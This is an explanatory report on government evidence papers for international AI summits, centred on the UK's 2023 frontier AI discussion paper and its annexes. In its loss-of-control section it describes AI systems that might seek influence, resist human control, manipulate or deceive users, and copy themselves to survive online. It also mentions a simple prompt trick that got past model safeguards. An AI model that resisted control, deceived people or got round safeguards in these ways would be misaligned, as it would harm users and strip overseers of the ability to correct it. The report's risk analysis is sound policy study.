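# Government discussion papers as shared evidence for international AI summits, and their limits

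## What is a pre-summit evidence paper, and how could it influence an agreement?

A pre-summit evidence paper is a published overview of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, commissioned by one or more governments to inform an international meeting. The UK government issued the first prominent example in October 2023, a week before it hosted the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park. AI had changed a great deal within a year, and the UK wanted delegations from nearly thirty countries to start from the same facts.

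The UK called its document a discussion paper, meaning a government publication that informs debate but does not state policy. It covered frontier AI, which the UK defined in 2023 as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, while narrow AI does only one or a few, such as predicting the structure of proteins. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, and a system that qualified in 2023 no longer does.

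Misuse and loss of control are two risks that come up in almost every text about these summits. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct AI systems that have significant influence.

### The summits

Governments have held four summits in the series since 2023, and a fifth has a date.

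| Summit | Date | Host | Outcome text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
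| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet known |

The summits' names reflect a shift in emphasis from safety to action and then to impact. The meetings also grew, from fewer than thirty governments and a small group of companies at Bletchley to over a thousand participants from more than a hundred countries in Paris. Any paper written for these meetings has therefore had to serve a larger and more varied audience each time, while less of the programme has covered the risks it describes.

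Geneva will host the next summit, in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva summit, which Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi, has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy use of AI. It also announces preparatory events where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can raise topics. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of the preparations.

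It is unclear whether the Geneva summit will produce a declaration. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a government press release, mentions "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" but no declaration. In motions presented in early October 2026, some members of parliament asked the government to work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support a network for independent evaluation and verification. The government has since said, without giving reasons, that it is willing to accept the motions, as cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports. The National Council, the lower house, decides next. If parliament adopts the motions, the host's aims for the Geneva text will be on record long before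 any evidence paper for that summit appears.

### How governments write an outcome text

A two-day meeting is too short for dozens of governments to negotiate a text, so officials do most of the work beforehand, as they do for the G7 and the G20. The host government sets the agenda and leads the drafting. Its officials write a first version and send it to the invited governments. In each government, the responsible ministry shows the draft to other ministries with a stake in it (foreign affairs, defence, trade) and returns amendments, such as a softer verb or a new sentence on development or human rights. The host merges the replies and sends out a new version. If two governments cannot agree on wording, the disputed words usually stay in square brackets until one side gives way or the sentence is removed. Senior officials settle the remaining disputes in the final days. Ministers or leaders,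 few of whom helped write the text, then endorse it.

Diplomats call such a text a communiqué while it is in draft, and sometimes afterwards. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, still referred to the "Bletchley Park Communique" on its second day (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Governments rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders have to infer much of this from dates. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, reported for Reuters that Britain published the declaration on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. Delegates held their first roundtable discussions that same day, but these are unlikely to have changed a text that was already published. Journalists had also obtained a draft communiqué before the summit began.

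This timetable is awkward for an evidence paper. If the paper comes out a week before the summit, most of the wording it might have informed is already fixed, and governments mainly have to decide whether to endorse the statement. That choice still matters, since the United States and the UK both declined to endorse the Paris statement. But officials may have read the paper before it was published. The host's own staff will have seen earlier versions and may have shared them with other governments.

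A summit can produce a declaration, a chair's statement, or both. A declaration is a text that countries endorse. It isn't legally binding, but every government listed has accepted every sentence. A chair's statement is the host's own summary of the meeting, which the other countries do not have to endorse. The Bletchley summit produced both. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes itself as a statement by the UK in its capacity as chair, and it records the declaration as a separate agreement made the previous day. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) have a still lighter status. They commit no country, including the UK, which published them as chair and "not as a UK government policy document".

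Some chair's statements fall between a host's own summary and a declaration, because the host attributes a view to a named group. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair reports that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. China, which had agreed to the declaration a day earlier, is not on that list. These distinctions matter when tracing an evidence paper's influence, because a host can put its own paper's language into its own summary without asking anyone, whereas other governments have at least reviewed and accepted the same language if it appears in a declaration.

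The distinction came up again in November 2026 at a meeting outside the series, the Special Summit on AI Safety held by the United Nations and Barbados in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that the summit ended with a call for countries to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* pointed out that the closing text was an appeal by the hosts rather than an agreement, and that nobody yet knew which governments would join it.

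### Who commissions the paper

The papers differ most in who commissions them. A single host government can commission one, as the UK did in 2023. It then controls the scope, authors and timetable, and can finish quickly. A group of countries can also commission one jointly, as with the International AI Safety Report, which about thirty countries back. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counts 96 experts behind the edition that appeared before the Paris summit. They include an Expert Advisory Panel that comments on drafts, with members nominated by thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the United Nations. The United Nations can also commission assessments for all its members, and has had a scientific panel on AI for that purpose since 2025.

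Whoever commissions a paper largely decides whose questions it answers. In Bridgetown, for example, Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, said that models performed markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and a thematic paper by the panel stressed the value of testing models in local languages, according to the Berliner Zeitung. A government that worries mainly about cyberattacks on its own banks might not have asked how well models work in those languages.

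None of this makes the papers statements of scientific consensus. Bommasani distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists about what it means, which people often confuse. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis available for AI policy, but holds that no proper mechanism for forming consensus existed when he wrote, before the UN panel was created. The report can cite studies that have not passed peer review. Its writers select sources by their own judgement of originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. This is sensible in a field where much of the important work never reaches a journal, but a delegate who cites the report relies on the writers' judgement as well as on the underlying studies.

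### Five routes from a paper to an agreement

A paper could influence an agreement in at least five ways. Each leaves different traces, and some are easier to find than others.

The simplest way a paper could influence an agreement is by shaping the summit's agenda. The host can turn the risks used as headings in the paper into session topics, so delegates discuss those risks rather than others. Evidence of this would be a match between the paper's headings and the programme. The first roundtable at Bletchley, on risks to global safety from the misuse of frontier AI, looks like a match, but the discussion paper may not have been its source. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction that included the meeting's scope and objectives, first appeared on 25 September, a month before the discussion paper. The same government prepared both, so a resemblance between them may only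 show that officials had settled on a subject before writing either.

A paper can also supply wording. Drafters under time pressure borrow published definitions and descriptions of risks, which saves them from arguing over new ones. A phrase from the paper that recurs in the outcome text is evidence of borrowing only if it is unusual. In the opening paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". "Trustworthy" had been standard vocabulary since the OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, so finding it in an evidence paper as well would not show that drafters took it from there. A distinctive sentence that was missing from an early draft, appeared in the paper and then turned up in the final text would be much better evidence.

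Scientists probably hope that a paper will influence an agreement by changing beliefs, so that a delegation reads it, comes to see a risk as more or less serious, and shifts its position. This kind of influence is also the hardest to detect. The evidence would be a difference between what a government said before and after reading the paper, ideally with a briefing note or an official's recollection that ties the change to the paper. Without that link, a shift in position is weak evidence that the paper had any influence. Bommasani contrasts the American speeches at two of the summits. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk"; in 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The evidence papers had become much more thorough between the two speeches, but the obvious explanation for the shift is the election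 held in that period.

A paper can also lead to new institutions. If it leaves many questions open, it can persuade governments to pay for further assessment, even if it never changes the wording of a declaration. This influence is easy to date because somebody has to announce the new body or report. The chair's statement on the state of the science, also in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records that the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Sunak said in his speech that he had proposed the report the week before, which is also when his government published its discussion paper. He named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The commission followed the paper, but this doesn't show that the paper caused it,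 since the host had put both forward within days of each other.

Finally, a government may use a paper to justify a position it already holds. Officials decide what they want the agreement to say, then use the paper's evidence to support it. This is not necessarily dishonest, because the position may be right and the evidence sound. The paper changes how the host argues, and perhaps how easily others go along, but not what the host wants. A sign of this is a draft agreement that predates the paper and already contains the substance the two have in common.

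These routes can operate together, and probably often do. A host might commission a paper to support an agenda it has already chosen, give the paper's definitions to the drafters, persuade a hesitant delegation and leave the summit with a mandate for a longer report. Similar wording in the paper and the declaration would then be a sign of both borrowing and justification. Comparing an early draft of the declaration with the final text, and knowing reliably when the paper was written, helps to distinguish the two. Substance that was in the draft before work on the paper began cannot have come from the paper, but substance added between the draft and the final text might have, provided that no other government or earlier document is a likelier source. Even a close match doesn't show what countries would have agreed without the paper.

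### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Environmental policy has a much longer history of such papers, and researchers have asked why some assessments influence governments and others don't. David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, proposed three tests. Salience means that an assessment is relevant to what decision-makers need to know when they need to know it. Credibility means that its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. Legitimacy means that people see its authors as fair, unbiased, and respectful of the differing values and interests of those affected. Ronald Mitchell and colleagues (2006), in *Global Environmental Assessments*, applied the same tests to a series of international cases. They stressed that each audience judges for itself, so one government may trust a report that another doubts.

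Definitions of legitimacy and credibility vary. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if its participants are experts and other scientists can easily join. He makes credibility depend partly on legitimacy, because he thinks policymakers should trust a conclusion only if it came from such a process, free of outside pressure. He is concerned with agreement among researchers. The older definitions are more useful here because a summit's audience is governments, for whom fairness applies to countries as well as to scientists.

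Strengthening one of the three qualities can weaken another, as Cash and colleagues emphasised. Suppose a host has ten weeks left before a summit. In that time, a handful of its own officials can write a paper that includes the models released that month and fits the agenda, so delegates will find it salient. But a delegation that nobody consulted may ask why the paper has several pages on engineered viruses and none on systems that fail in that delegation's languages, and may conclude that the host picked the risks to suit itself. The host could make the paper more legitimate, and greatly weaken that objection, by inviting every country to nominate an expert and answering every comment. However, the work would take most of a year and require an evidence cut-off, a date after which no new findings are added. The paper would then be less salient because it would not cover the newest models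 by the time delegates read it.

How much each quality matters depends on how the paper influences the agreement. A paper needs little legitimacy to set the agenda, because a host that controls the programme can build sessions around it even if other countries consider it one-sided. To supply wording, a paper mostly has to reach the drafters on time. Persuading a sceptical government is much harder, because its officials must believe both that the science is sound and that nobody has slanted it against them.

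## What did the UK's 2023 discussion paper say, and how was it produced?

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK published a discussion paper made up of a main paper and two annexes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the main paper, on what frontier AI could do in 2023, how it might improve and what risks it posed. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote Annex A on the risks of future models. Annex B is a short assessment of the security risks up to 2025 from generative AI, which creates new text, images or other content.

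Official sources differ by a day on when all this appeared. The publication page for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) gives 25 October 2023. The press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), gives Thursday 26 October, although its own web page is dated 25 October. Officials may have put everything online on the Wednesday evening, in time for Rishi Sunak's speech on AI the next day.

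The government added Annex C, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), to the publication page only on 28 April 2025, though the annex's cover is dated January 2024. Nobody at Bletchley could have read it in that form, but Annex A already contained shorter versions of its five scenarios.

### Authors, reviewers and sources

Eight outside experts with differing views of AI reviewed the main paper. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano had publicly warned that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, while Arvind Narayanan was a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about what AI can do. The other five were Alexander Babuta, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid and Irene Solaiman. According to the acknowledgements in the web version, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, the panel "only provided comments for consideration" and the text does not represent the members' views.

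The panel had less power than journal referees, who can hold up an article until its authors have answered them. The department could accept or ignore any comment, and the publication page includes neither the comments nor any replies. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether a caveat in a sentence on bioweapons, for example, came from the department or a reviewer.

The acknowledgements also contain a disclaimer that the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The disclaimer is accurate for regulation, on which the department proposed nothing, but less accurate for research. In the introduction, the UK government says it "believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that it discusses the risks to "galvanize action to mitigate them". The same conclusion appears in the subtitle of the original PDF, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks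 from frontier AI* (2023), which is "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk".

Most of the evidence is public. The main paper's 279 notes mainly cite academic papers, preprints and announcements by AI companies. A few cite then-unpublished work, such as a forthcoming analysis by the research group Epoch of how fast the algorithms behind language models were improving. The field moves so quickly that waiting for journal publication would have excluded most of the work from 2023.

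The government also drew attention to its use of UK intelligence assessments, which readers could not see. The press release mentions them, and in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) Sunak called publication a "highly unusual step" because the analysis included "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* gives them less prominence, listing them alongside existing and new research, expert insights and open sources. Annex B has no references, so a foreign delegation could not tell whether a judgement was based on secret reporting or a news article.

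Some of this material evidently reached the main paper too. Both texts include, in almost the same words, the judgement that AI will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, and their descriptions of AI-assisted hacking are nearly identical. This may have added credibility for governments that already share intelligence with the UK, but other governments had to take it on trust.

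The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* had the widest consultation. GO-Science did its research between April and September 2023 and thanked over 50 experts for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". The listed contributors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Michael Wooldridge and Shannon Vallor, and officials from bodies ranging from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ to the Food Standards Agency. They also include seven people from Google DeepMind, among them its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but only one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. GO-Science could easily reach a laboratory with its headquarters in London, but as a result Google DeepMind had far more chances to comment than its rivals.

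### What models could do, and why the department expected more

The UK government began by explaining how developers build a model such as GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced at the time. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of documents and learns to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data, so that it does particular tasks well or behaves as they intend. Pre-training uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its core abilities.

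By late 2023 such models could converse fluently, write working software from plain-language instructions, do well in school and undergraduate exams, and summarise long documents. The department also described specific failures. The models invented facts and presented them with confidence, which researchers call hallucination, and became less reliable over long tasks. They also did worse when someone reworded a familiar question, which suggests that they relied partly on memorised text.

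AI agents, which combine a model with software that lets it plan and carry out a series of actions, were weaker still and often got stuck in loops. A note in the main paper describes a test by the evaluation group ARC Evals, in which agents built on GPT-4 and Claude were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires.

Tests before release could also understate what a model can do, because people with access to the finished model can improve it with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, further fine-tuning, or software that breaks a task into steps. These improvements cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A model that seems harmless when its developer tests it may therefore be able to do more months later.

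The department expected rapid progress to continue for several years because computing power, data and algorithms were all improving. It reported that the number of operations used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over a decade, which is a doubling roughly every five months. Each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result, and training data had grown by over 50 per cent.

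The figure of 55 million is less certain than it appears. In a note to the same passage, the UK government says that spending on compute had grown by about 200 per cent a year, while the price of compute had fallen by about 30 per cent a year. These rates imply that compute rose a little over fourfold each year, or about two million-fold in ten years. The two estimates may cover different periods or different sets of models, and both show extraordinary growth. But when growth compounds this quickly, the total depends heavily on the starting date.

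Under what researchers call scaling laws, a model's error at predicting the next word falls in a regular way as compute and data increase, so developers can estimate that error before they train the model. Average scores on broad tests follow the estimate fairly well, but a particular ability may show no improvement over a long range of model sizes and then rise suddenly. The department cited both Jason Wei and colleagues, who reported such jumps in 2022, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who questioned a year later whether the jumps were real. It concluded only that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain.

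The department was also cautious about how long the trend would last. To keep up the pace after 2030, developers might have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find more good data than the internet readily offers. The department reported that in some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. It added that these surveys had critics, and that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years.

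### Six conditions that make risks worse

Before discussing particular harms, the UK government described six conditions that could worsen many of them. It is hard to design a safe model for open-ended uses such as free conversation, because developers cannot foresee every request. In 2023, users could often get past a model's safeguards just by telling it to begin its answer by agreeing. Developers also cannot write down exactly what they want a model to do, so they train it on measures of human preferences, and it may learn something slightly different. This is known as the specification problem.

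Evaluation was no more advanced. Safety tests were ad hoc, without agreed standards. Researchers studying the inner workings of models had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy versions. Tests of behaviour cover only the situations testers think to try.

It is also hard to track how people use a model after its release. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, which allows it to monitor use and withdraw access. Or it can release the whole model, which then remains available permanently, and anyone can cheaply remove its safety features. Even an interface does not give complete protection. Researchers used responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model without the same safeguards.

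The other conditions concern institutions and markets. Standards bodies were still working on AI safety standards, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves. Developers gain from releasing a product quickly but bear only part of any harm it causes to others, a market failure that the department compared to carbon emissions. A company that spends longer on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. The high cost of training also favours a few large firms, which could leave users with less choice and less control over their data. The department did not discuss how these last two problems interact, although companies with fewer competitors might feel less pressure to rush.

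This is probably the strongest part of the main paper. Most of it describes things that anyone could observe in 2023, so delegates could find it persuasive without accepting any forecast about future AI.

### Societal harms and misuse

The department sorted the harms into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It said its examples were selective, and critics soon objected to what it left out.

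The UK government discussed the spread of false information, disruption to jobs, and bias as societal harms. Models make realistic falsehoods easy to produce, and they also invent claims that users then pass on in good faith. The regulator Ofcom had found that 30 per cent of British adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or did not consider the question. The government named IT, finance and law among the sectors most exposed to job disruption, but noted that 60 per cent of today's job categories did not exist in 1940, so new work might again make up for work lost to machines. It also explained that removing race and gender from the training data tends not to prevent bias, because a model can still infer them from names and places.

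The discussion of misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Models could already help design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments, and studies had shown that they might explain how to acquire dangerous materials. But no study had yet controlled for what someone could find with a search engine, so it was unclear how much models added. The department therefore judged the impact of current systems to be limited, with significant barriers to novel laboratory work, and was mostly concerned about the near future.

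The department treated cyberattacks as a more immediate problem. Criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of trusted contacts and write persuasive phishing messages, and AI had helped to create viruses that change over time to avoid detection. Here too, the department thought current models gave limited help because they often hallucinated, but it expected that help to grow. Defenders can use the same tools. The department thought defence might lag in the short term, but left open which side would gain more in the end.

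On disinformation, the paper cited experiments from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, in which people correctly identified text by the larger models only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. It also acknowledged that human-written disinformation was already cheap, so the worry was more about AI tailoring messages to each person than about cost.

The paper's scope also caused a problem in the biology passages. The UK government stated at the outset that the paper would not cover powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It then had to discuss AlphaFold anyway, because general-purpose models can direct specialised biological tools and make them easier to use. The summit itself had a wider scope. A diagram in the paper's introduction shows that it included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering.

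### Loss of control

Loss of control takes up about three pages of the main paper. The UK government described two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, or AI systems might seek influence at people's expense.

The department supported the gradual version with examples from existing systems. It wrote that recommendation algorithms increase the consumption of extremist content and that medical algorithms had misdiagnosed patients in the United States. Organisations keep using such systems because they are cheaper or because they often do at least as well as people. As an economy comes to depend on them, restoring human control becomes more expensive. These examples come from narrow AI, so they are evidence of how people behave around automated systems but reveal little about frontier models.

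In the other version, an AI system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. Somebody might give it that disposition, such as a terrorist group that wants to cause widespread harm or one of the people who believe that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. The system might also have goals that its developers did not intend. The evidence was that researchers had seen many cases of unintended goal-directed behaviour in the laboratory. The rest of the case is an argument that many different goals are easier to achieve with more influence and less interference, so a system that consistently pursues almost any of them might resist human control without anyone telling it to. The department reported that some researchers doubted whether anyone could assess such scenarios, while others thought them the default outcome of current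 AI development.

The department presented more evidence on capability, most of it about manipulation. A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 had quickly built up intimacy with its users, one of whom claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat a user's own views, and they told more persuasive lies in simple deception games. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that had a built-in opinion, and many then moved towards that opinion. The department also cited the cyber abilities it had already described, and considered whether AI could copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. No system could do this, but agents had managed some of the relevant tasks.

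These findings show that models can influence people, sometimes without anyone intending it, but they do not show a model trying to gain control of anything. The department did not claim otherwise, and it judged that models at the time were not capable enough to pose a significant risk. Even a system with both the disposition and the capability would cause a catastrophe only if it also had, or gained, control over something with major effects, such as military or financial systems. The section concludes that this is "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

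The argument needs three conditions to hold together, so people who read the same evidence can reach very different conclusions. Suppose one reader gives each condition a 30 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 80 per cent. The first would put the risk at about 3 per cent and the second at about 50 per cent. The department gave no probabilities, so its text is compatible with both.

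Where experts disagreed, the main paper generally reported both views with words such as "some" and "many" and seldom indicated which had the better evidence. On loss of control, it reported that many experts think the likelihood is very low and that many are concerned it is a real possibility. This is fair to both sides, and it may have been the only wording the reviewers would accept, since Narayanan and Christiano were on the same panel. But it would not have told a minister how worried to be. The UK government also acknowledged that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", so the evidence it presents leans towards risk despite the caveats.

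### A case for research

The UK government concluded that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood", because they can reinforce one another and could cause significant harm. It called for a shared understanding of the risks so that countries could coordinate, and for continued international work on safety. It did not propose a licensing scheme, limits on training, or mandatory tests for companies.

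The argument for more research fits the evidence, because when nobody knows how likely a harm is or how to test for it, learning more is much easier to justify than any particular law. The argument also suits a summit host, since hardly any government objects to research. The department's reason for acting was as much economic as protective. It described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, a reason that even a government mainly interested in growth could accept.

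### Annex A: five futures for 2030

GO-Science wrote Annex A to help policymakers prepare for models that did not yet exist. It asked experts when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070, and also included "never". Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science pointed out that many experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally cannot examine the models. It also doubted that the concept was useful, because a model's capabilities and how people use it can make it dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI.

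Annex A sorts future risks into eight categories. AI might give malicious people new capabilities, or well-meaning people might misapply it. It might perform badly at its intended task, interact unpredictably with other AI systems, or disturb social, political and economic systems. People might lose control of an autonomous model or come to rely on AI so heavily that they could not stop. Finally, public concern about AI might prevent people from enjoying its benefits. GO-Science thought that work on present harms would also help prepare for some future ones, and that it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones.

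The discussion paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that AI could threaten human existence, while noting that many experts considered this very unlikely. This is a weak claim, because it is nearly impossible to rule out a danger from technology that nobody has built. Annex A goes further than the main paper by listing measures that governments could consider, such as requiring developers to report the training of large models and to carry out safety assessments, but it recommends none of them.

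The scenarios rest on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. GO-Science explained how it had chosen the scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to Annex C. It took two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gives 32 combinations, and discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Annex C scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty.

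| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI: powerful open-source agents spread suddenly | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce: narrow systems automate many jobs | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West": many moderately capable systems, widespread misuse | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge: a company claims to have built AGI | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
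| AI disappoints: progress slows and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science deliberately left new government policies and largely favourable outcomes out of the five scenarios, because it wanted officials to test their plans against difficult conditions. The cooperation scores in the last column are striking for a paper meant to inform an international summit. None is above 3, and the highest is for the scenario where AI matters least.

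GO-Science acknowledged in Annex C that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for Bletchley, and that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives. GO-Science says departments across the British government have since used the scenarios to test policies. It published the new set in June 2026 because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

### Annex B: security risks to 2025

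Annex B is much shorter and reads like an intelligence assessment. It excludes military uses and covers only the period to 2025. It forecasts that, over the following eighteen months, generative AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones, but will sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It rates digital risks such as fraud and hacking as the most likely and highest in impact. It also forecasts that risks to politics and society, such as large-scale deception, will become as significant by 2025, and that physical risks will rise as companies build AI into infrastructure.

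They also named six types of risk that could be the most significant by 2025: cyberattacks, new weaknesses in systems that use AI, the erosion of trust in information, political influence, insecure use of AI by organisations, and instructions for weapons.

In Annex B, the UK government used a "probability yardstick" to give each expression of likelihood a numerical range, which makes many of the judgements precise enough to check afterwards.

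| Expression | Probability | A judgement in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less sophisticated attackers will be able to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks will rise as more physical systems use generative AI |
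| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing, by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

For many threats, the authors wrote that AI "can" or "could" do something, and neither word is on the yardstick. For example, they wrote that generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and "could" speed up a fall in the remaining barriers. They attached a probability to only one judgement about sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists, the fairly reassuring one that the need for physical supplies will almost certainly remain an obstacle.

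In his speech on 26 October, Sunak called the reports a "stark warning", and the first danger he named was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The paper described fraud and hacking as more likely threats, and said it was uncertain whether a chatbot gave a would-be attacker more help than a search engine. Nothing the UK government had published contradicted Sunak, but people who knew the paper only from his speech would not have guessed either point.

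## What did the 2023 paper leave out?

The department could not cover every risk of AI in a paper that delegates had a week to read. It acknowledged some omissions in the text, but readers will find others, such as copyright, only if they search for those topics.

### Omissions that the department declared

Besides AlphaFold, the UK government gave two examples of narrow systems that the main paper would not cover: the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3. Image generators were as hard to exclude as AlphaFold. The department warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos often made with narrow tools, and used nine pictures from such tools to show how fast AI had improved.

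The paper also leaves out older and cheaper general-purpose models because they don't match the most advanced ones. The diagram of the summit's scope lists "sub-frontier foundation models" as excluded. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Nicole Wheeler, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought the summit's focus was appropriate, but this exclusion was her one misgiving. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, she wrote that it limited governments' ability to regulate models already in use, and that a capable model might escape restrictions as soon as a better one appeared. Her concern is consistent with Annex B, in which the UK government treated the spread of open-source models as a matter of global security because some lack effective safeguards, even though it expected them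 to stay behind the leading commercial models.

The department also said it had picked "some salient examples" of risk and omitted many others. It did not name the others or explain how it judged salience. Delegates could have learned from even one line on each whether the department considered that risk minor, had left it to another forum or had not looked into it.

The paper also doesn't compare harms with benefits, because the department concentrated on evidence for risks. The department mentioned benefits such as faster drug discovery in the introduction, and later cited studies in which AI improved the work of consultants and call-centre staff. But it wrote that openly released models could enable misuse and were also "essential for innovation" without giving readers a way to weigh one against the other.

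### Omissions that it did not declare

A delegate might have expected the main paper to deal with each of the following topics.

| Topic | What the text of the main paper contains |
|---|---|
| Policy options | No proposed laws or duties for companies. The nearest thing is a reference to researchers who think AI developers should learn from aviation, healthcare and nuclear engineering |
| Probability of harms | No figures. The forecasts with percentages concern the arrival of human-level AI |
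| Military use | Military systems, as something AI might come to control; weapons design, as a possible skill of future AI agents |
| State surveillance | Nothing. Surveillance appears once, as a possible result of weak competition between AI companies |
| Privacy | Passing mentions, mostly of personal data lost in cyberattacks |
| Copyright | Nothing. Intellectual property appears only as something that AI companies own or hackers steal |
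| Environmental cost | Nothing. Climate change appears only as an analogy |
| Priorities of poorer countries | Nothing on access to AI or on development. One sentence concerns cultures and languages missing from training data |

Copyright and environmental impact are the most surprising gaps, because the department discussed closely related subjects. It described how developers had used data "scraped from the internet", but did not say whether its writers had agreed. It reported an enormous rise in the computing power used for training and gave the cost in pounds, but gave no figure for electricity, water or emissions.

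The probabilities are missing partly because of how the material was presented. The main paper uses expressions such as "almost certainly" and "highly likely", but the yardstick for them is in Annex B, so someone who read only the main paper would not know that they might stand for numerical ranges. It is also unclear whether the department always meant them that way.

Annex B lists child sexual abuse images among the digital risks most likely to materialise by 2025, but the text of the main paper never mentions them. The department also welcomed AI as a way to improve public services, but did not discuss what happens to citizens when a public body using AI makes a wrong decision about them.

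### The summit's scope
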